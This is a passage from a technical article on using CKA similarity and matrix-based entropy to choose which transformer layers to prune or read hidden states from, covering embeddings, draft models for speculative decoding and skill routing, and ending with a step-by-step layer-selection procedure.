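Similarity didn't reliably predict which blocks the map could replace. In one model, TabICL, the last block's output was the least similar to the other blocks' outputs, but the map could replace that block completely. A drop in similarity is therefore weak evidence that a layer does specialised work. Replacing the layer with an affine map is a good second test, because it distinguishes a change of format from a computation the network can't easily do without.

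Averages can hide which inputs are most affected by removing a layer. Gong and colleagues found a long plateau of high CKA in the middle of TabPFN-3, another model for tables, and most predictions settled well before the final layer. But later layers improved accuracy most on ambiguous inputs, those close to examples from another class. Shuffling or reversing the order of the layers also reduced accuracy on most tasks. The plateau therefore did not mean that the layers were interchangeable, and testing only easy inputs could have missed the value of the later layers.

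The most direct application of adjacent-layer CKA is in robotics, where vision-language-action models take camera images and a written instruction and produce robot movements. *Finetuning Vision-Language-Action Models Requires Fewer Layers Than You Think* (2026) describes a method that computes CKA between consecutive layers from a single pass over sample data, groups highly similar consecutive layers into runs, and always keeps the first layer of each run. The method then deletes the most similar of the remaining layers and trains the shortened model on the robot's task.

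The method removed up to half of the layers while roughly matching the full models' performance. When the model π₀ had only 10% of the usual training data for a set of simulated tasks, the shortened version succeeded in 84.6% of attempts and the full version in 77.7%. The deleted layers may still have been useful in the full model, because a smaller model is less likely to overfit a small dataset, and training after the cut can let the remaining layers take over lost functions. The researchers use CKA only to choose candidate layers for removal, because high similarity doesn't guarantee that a layer can be removed safely.

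*AutoPruner* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested similar models more directly by skipping each layer in turn on 24 sample inputs and measuring how much the robot's intended movements changed. Some layers strongly affected movement despite high representation similarity. The number of layers a model could lose also depended on the task. In two of the three models, the researchers removed fewer layers for a set of longer tasks than for the other sets.

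Retraining complicates these tests. Lin and colleagues found two sets of deletions where the one that did less damage at first ended up worse after the same retraining. With enough retraining, they reduced the model OpenVLA-OFT from 32 layers to 4 on one set of tasks, and its success rate fell only from 98.2% to 92.6%. This shows that a four-layer network can learn those tasks, but not that the other 28 layers were redundant in the original.

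### When high CKA justifies trying a removal

High CKA is a good enough reason to try removing a block of layers if:

1. The score compares the block's input with its output, because small changes inside the block can add up.
2. The score stays high after debiasing and without extreme tokens.
3. Cosine similarity is also high, so the next layer will receive hidden states pointing in roughly the directions it expects.
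4. The block doesn't include the first few layers or the last one.

The researcher should first delete the whole high-CKA block without retraining, and compare the damage with that from deleting each of several other blocks of the same length from the middle of the network. The test data should include the hardest inputs and any task that needs several steps, such as mathematics. If deleting the high-CKA block does no less damage than deleting the others, CKA was not a useful guide for that model, as happened with Amber.

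If the model fails badly, an affine map is worth trying before giving up on removing the layers. Retraining should come last. Someone who only wants a smaller model can judge it by its performance after retraining, but a claim that the layers were redundant should rest on the result before retraining. Self-repair may have hidden part of what the layers did even in that earlier result.

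## Using the measures to choose a layer

Most people who compute these measures want to read hidden states from a layer, not remove one. A search engine uses the hidden states to make a vector for each document, while a draft model uses them to help predict the next few words. Published advice on which layer to use conflicts. One research group recommends the layer with the lowest entropy, another recommends layers with high entropy, and both have supporting experiments.

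### Low entropy for text embeddings

A text embedding is a single vector for a whole text, often the average of its token vectors. Skean and colleagues tested embeddings from every layer of several models on 32 tasks, including classifying texts, grouping them and scoring how similar two sentences are. On nearly every task, a middle layer did better than the last one. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often around mid-depth.

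In a conference presentation, Skean and colleagues used this finding to recommend the layer with the lowest prompt entropy in left-to-right transformers when no labelled data is available. They put the gain at 5–10% with no extra training. Stopping at that layer also saves computation, about half if it is the 16th of 32.

The evidence for middle layers is stronger than the evidence for the entropy rule. BERT's middle layers also beat its last layer, although BERT has no compression valley. Picking the best layer after seeing all the scores also introduces some selection bias. If 23 middle layers were no better than the last one, and their scores had independent errors of 0.5 points, the best of them would still score about one point above their true level. This could explain part of a 2% gain but not a 16% gain.

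To support the link with entropy, Skean and colleagues correlated several measures with task scores across the layers of Pythia-410M. All the correlations were strong, but entropy's was not the strongest. Curvature, InfoNCE and DiME did particularly well. Curvature is how sharply the path through successive token vectors turns, while InfoNCE and DiME measure whether a layer gives similar vectors to two misspelt copies of the same text. But correlations across the layers of one model are weak evidence. If scores peak in the middle layers, any measure that dips there will correlate with them, and so will a layer's distance from the middle.

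### High entropy for a draft model

Goel and colleagues chose layers for speculative decoding, which generates text faster when the large model accepts more of the draft model's guesses. In the EAGLE methods, the draft model also receives hidden states from the large model. EAGLE2 uses the last layer, and EAGLE3 uses three layers at fixed positions, which are layers 2, 18 and 33 in Qwen3-4B (numbered 0 to 35).

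There are 7,140 ways to choose three layers out of 36, too many to train a draft model for each. Goel and colleagues search for a good set in four steps:

1. Run the large model on 200 sample conversations and keep the least predictable 30% of token positions.
2. Compute each layer's matrix-based entropy from these positions and keep the layers with the highest values.
3. Join each of these layers to others, so that each row contains both layers' vectors side by side, and keep the pairs with the highest entropy.
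4. Extend the pairs to triples in the same way and choose the triple with the highest entropy.

A second version adds CKA by considering only layers with a high transition score, where similarity to the rest of the network changes sharply.

Filtering the tokens reduced the variance in entropy between prompts by 48% in layers 0–6, 46% in layers 7–28 and 36% in layers 29–35, while the curve kept its shape. For the early layers, this makes the mean about as precise as doubling the number of prompts would. But a more precise ranking of layers may not produce a better draft model. Testing whether it does would require training another draft model on layers chosen without the filter.

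The table shows the average number of tokens accepted per pass, over two sizes of draft and two sampling settings.

| Layers given to the draft model | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer only (EAGLE2) | 4.07 | 4.16 |
| Three layers with the lowest joint entropy | 4.10 | – |
| Three at fixed positions (EAGLE3) | 4.25 | 4.38 |
| One high-entropy layer | 4.28 | 4.33 |
| Three with high joint entropy | 4.34 | 4.34 |
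| Three chosen by entropy and CKA | 4.29 | 4.28 |

In Qwen, the three high-entropy layers beat the standard three by 1.6% to 2.2%, depending on the setting. In Llama, they were 1.0% worse on average. Goel and colleagues attribute this to Llama's layers being more alike, so that evenly spaced layers already work well. The results tables don't include the spread across repeated training runs, so it is hard to tell whether differences this small are reliable.

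Adding CKA made the results slightly worse. With three layers, the version that used CKA accepted fewer tokens in all eight combinations of model and setting. Limiting the search to layers at sharp transitions may have excluded better ones.

The low-entropy set had the lowest acceptance rate of the three-layer sets. The last layer alone did slightly worse in all four Qwen settings, although Goel and colleagues report that the low-entropy set had the lowest rate. That set consisted of layers 0, 1 and 35, with none from the middle of the network, so we can't infer much from its poor result about the middle layers that Skean and colleagues recommend.

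High entropy alone was not enough either, because Llama's first layer has high entropy. When choosing a single layer, Goel and colleagues therefore also required it to be in the second half of the network.

Joining layers also gives more weight to those with long vectors, because the Gram matrix of the joined table is the sum of the layers' Gram matrices. Suppose two tokens have vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) at one layer, and both have (10, 0) at another. The first layer has an entropy of 0.69 nats, but the joined table has 0.03. If both layers are first scaled to the same total squared length, the joined entropy is 0.56. Scaling makes sense here because the draft model learns its own weights for each layer's features and can correct for differences in length.

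### One vector per text or detail for every token

The two rules serve different purposes, so they conflict less than they seem to. Suppose a layer gives all the tokens in an article about ferries nearly the same vector, and all the tokens in an article about taxes nearly the same second vector. Prompt entropy is then close to zero for each article, and the average vector identifies the topic. But the hidden states wouldn't indicate whether the latest word was "left" or "early", so a draft model would have little basis for predicting the next one.

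Embeddings must also differ between texts, so a good layer for them should have low prompt entropy and high dataset entropy, after centring.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues compared two ways of using a model's layers on the same multiple-choice science questions. When they trained a linear classifier on each layer, accuracy peaked between 25% and 75% of the way through the network and then declined. When they passed the hidden states directly through the model's output head, accuracy in the larger models stayed mostly flat until 40% to 60% depth, then rose sharply. Predictions of Wikipedia text also improved up to the last layer, with perplexity falling from over 10,000 in early layers to between 10 and 25. They repeated the 32 embedding tasks on larger left-to-right models, where middle layers performed 10–20% better than early and late ones.

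They conclude that the choice of layer should depend on the task. This is good advice, but their comparison favours the last layer for generation because the output head was trained only on that layer's output. Fitting a small affine map to each layer first, as the tuned lens does, would be fairer. The evidence that compression helps embeddings is also weaker than it looks. They place the compressed phase between 20% and 85% depth, so a peak in embedding performance between 25% and 75% would fall inside it whether or not compression caused the peak.

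Drafting also differs somewhat from predicting the next token, because a draft model has to guess several tokens ahead. The large model predicts the next token from its last layer, but in Qwen3-4B, layer 28 was much more useful to the draft model than the last layer.

### A layer that works only with a trained read-out

The best layer also depends on how the hidden states will be read. *The Router Within* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for a language model to find the right skill for a task from a large library. Each skill is a document of instructions that the model can load when needed. The method uses two trained linear maps to compare hidden states from the task with stored hidden states from each skill.

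They chose the layer by entropy. For 500 skill documents, they removed the token with the longest vector and computed the entropy of the remaining tokens at every layer of Qwen3-32B. The median entropy rose through the first two-thirds of the network, then fell from 4.01 to 1.83 from one layer to the next, and was lowest at layer 44 of 64.

To check this choice, they trained the two maps separately at layers 32, 44, 55, 58, 60 and 63. With the trained maps, layer 44 placed the right skills in the top 20 most often. With untrained cosine similarity, it was the second-worst of 34 layers, placing 50.3% of the right skills in the top 20, compared with 91.6% for layer 60.

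Chen and colleagues conclude that raw similarity can't read the compressed states. The first token can't be responsible, because they excluded it. But a large vector shared by all the other tokens could produce both the low entropy and the poor cosine scores. Suppose that a query and two documents all contain the same vector of length 10, plus an individual part at right angles to it:

| Vector | Length of individual part | Cosine with the query's individual part | Cosine with the whole query |
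|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant document | 2 | 0.5 | 0.985 |
| Irrelevant document | 1 | 0 | 0.990 |

The query's individual part has length 1. The irrelevant document scores higher because the shared vector makes up more of it. A trained map could learn to filter out the shared vector, and subtracting the average vector before computing the cosine would remove it without any training. If this centring improved layer 44's score a lot, a shared vector would be a likely cause of the original low score.

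The check on trained maps supports layer 44 only over the five other layers tested, four of which are much deeper. It does not show whether layer 40 or 48 would have been better. When Chen and colleagues rebuilt the system with a Gemma model, they used validation data to select block 34 of 60.

### Meaning may become clearer after the lowest point

Rizwan and colleagues tested whether embeddings reflect what a text means or only which words it contains. Each test has three sentences, such as "The dog chased the cat", "The cat was chased by the dog" and "The cat chased the dog". The first two mean the same thing, while the third uses the same words as the first but means something different. A layer passes if it places the first two closer to each other than either is to the third. Random vectors would pass a third of the time.

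In Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 models, performance with averaged token vectors often dipped in the middle layers. Many embedding tasks showed a similar dip, though reranking and clustering did not. The dip, at roughly 40–60% depth, included the layers where entropy reached its lowest point and began to rise again. Paraphrases separated cleanly from misleading sentences only in later layers, after entropy had begun to rise. The best scores on the embedding tasks usually came from the last few layers, though not always from the very last.

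This directly contradicts the lowest-entropy rule, since both groups used tasks from the same benchmark. The averaging may explain some of the difference if it includes the first token, which dominates the mean in the layers where entropy is lowest. The results for last-token embeddings fit this explanation, because they mostly levelled off or improved slowly instead of dipping.

But this can't be the whole explanation, because Rizwan and colleagues also found a dip in a model with full attention in both directions, whose entropy stayed roughly constant with depth. So the middle layers can lose meaning without an entropy valley. Repeating the tests on the same models without the first token would show how much of the disagreement remains.

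Even models trained specifically to produce embeddings had trouble distinguishing sentences that differed only in an attribute, such as a colour, or in the relation between two things. Tests with misspelt copies, like those behind InfoNCE and DiME, would not reveal this weakness because they only check whether an embedding stays the same when the spelling changes.

### Choosing with labels

A few labelled examples allow a more direct choice. *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations* (Batra, Gumber and colleagues, 2026) introduces LOES, which selects several layers and joins their vectors. LOES starts by fitting a ridge regression, a linear prediction that penalises large weights and takes only seconds because it has an exact solution. It first chooses the layer that best combines accurate predictions of the labels with evenly spread variance. For each remaining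 layer, it removes what the chosen layers already contain, then measures how much of the remaining error the layer can explain. It adds the best layer and repeats until it has three or four.

They compared this with other choices on seven text classification tasks. The table shows average accuracy in percent, recalculated from the individual task scores because two of the published averages don't match them.

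| Layers used | ModernBERT | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 54.3 | 67.6 |
| Last four layers | 56.3 | 71.0 |
| Four chosen by entropy | 61.6 | 71.3 |
| Four chosen by LOES | 64.9 | 73.3 |

Choosing by entropy gave 62% of LOES's improvement over the last four layers in ModernBERT, but only 15% in BERT-large. Both models read text in both directions, so the comparison doesn't test the lowest-entropy rule on the kind of model where it should work best.

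Much of the benefit may come from using layers at different depths. On two of the tasks, four random layers of ModernBERT reached 77.5% and 93.9%, compared with 74.6% and 91.9% for the four chosen by entropy and 78.5% and 94.5% for those chosen by LOES. Random choices can vary a lot, so these results don't prove that entropy is worse than chance, but any selection rule should have to beat random selection.

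One of the most useful criteria in LOES is how evenly a layer's variance across texts is spread, which can be measured without labels. On a task that sorts requests by subject, selecting layers only by how well they predicted the labels gave 90.6% accuracy, and adding this criterion raised it to 95.9%. This fits the idea that a good embedding layer keeps different texts well apart, whatever happens to the tokens within each one.

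Choosing layers also required very few labels. Batra and colleagues reached 95.9% on this task when they used 64 labelled examples to choose the layers, and 96.0% when they used 512. The classifier that used the chosen layers still needed its own training data.

For text generation, the next token in any text can serve as the label. Chang, Deng and Chen (2025) estimate how much information each layer holds about that token in *The Generalization Ridge*. They apply matrix-based entropy with a Gaussian kernel to the last token's hidden state and the next token's starting vector. In several models, the estimate peaked before the final layers. They interpret the peak as the point where the model holds the most general information, before later layers rely on memorised patterns.

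The researchers' results for GPT-2 small are a reason for caution. They fine-tuned the model to continue number sequences that followed modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around at a fixed value, like hours on a clock. The training sequences used one such value, and the test sequences used that value and others.

| Layer | Estimated information | Accuracy, trained value | Accuracy, other values |
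|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.294 | 0.6% | 42.0% |
| 10 | 0.330 | 72.9% | 56.9% |
| 11 | 0.330 | 100% | 42.9% |
| 12 | 0.150 | 100% | 41.4% |

The estimate halved between layers 11 and 12, but accuracy barely changed. Between layers 10 and 11, the estimate didn't change, while accuracy on unfamiliar sequences dropped by 14 points. Accuracy would therefore be a better guide than the estimate for choosing a layer.

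Chang and colleagues also froze the model and trained only a multiplier for each layer's update. Multipliers trained on unfamiliar sequences gave the final layers less weight than those trained on familiar ones. This is a good reason to test an earlier layer when the model will be used on texts that differ from its training data.

### A shortlist and a test

Entropy and CKA are most useful for reducing dozens of layers to a handful worth testing:

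1. Decide how to read the hidden states: cosine similarity, a trained classifier or a draft model. The best layer for one may be among the worst for another.
2. Compute prompt entropy at each layer after removing extreme tokens and centring the rest. For text embeddings, compute centred dataset entropy as well.
3. Use debiased CKA to divide the network into runs of similar layers, and take one or two candidates from each run. For embeddings, prefer low prompt entropy and high dataset entropy. For token-level uses, prefer high prompt entropy.
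4. Add the last layer and one at about three-quarters depth, whatever their scores.
5. Compare the candidates on a small labelled set, using the read-out chosen in step 1. For cosine similarity, subtract the average vector first.
6. Measure the winner's performance on new examples, because the score that made it win is probably too high.

The fourth step is a safeguard because the best layers were sometimes well past the entropy minimum. If CKA groups nearly the whole network into one run, as it might in Llama-3.1-8B, a few evenly spaced layers are enough.

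Two hundred labelled texts are enough to detect fairly large differences between layers. At 80% accuracy, the standard error of each layer's score is 2.8 points, but comparing the layers text by text is more precise. Suppose two layers give different results on 20 of the 200 texts, and one is right on 15 of them while the other is right on 5. The first layer's accuracy is 5 points higher, and a difference at least this large in either direction would occur by chance about 4% of the time. Smaller differences need more texts, especially if there are several candidate layers. If two layers are too close to separate, the earlier one is better because it takes less computation.

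A candidate set of layers for a draft model can be tested by briefly training a small draft model on it and counting the tokens accepted. This count can then be compared with the counts for the standard fixed positions and for a random set of the same size. Repeating the training with different random starting weights would show whether a 2% gain is larger than the normal variation between runs.
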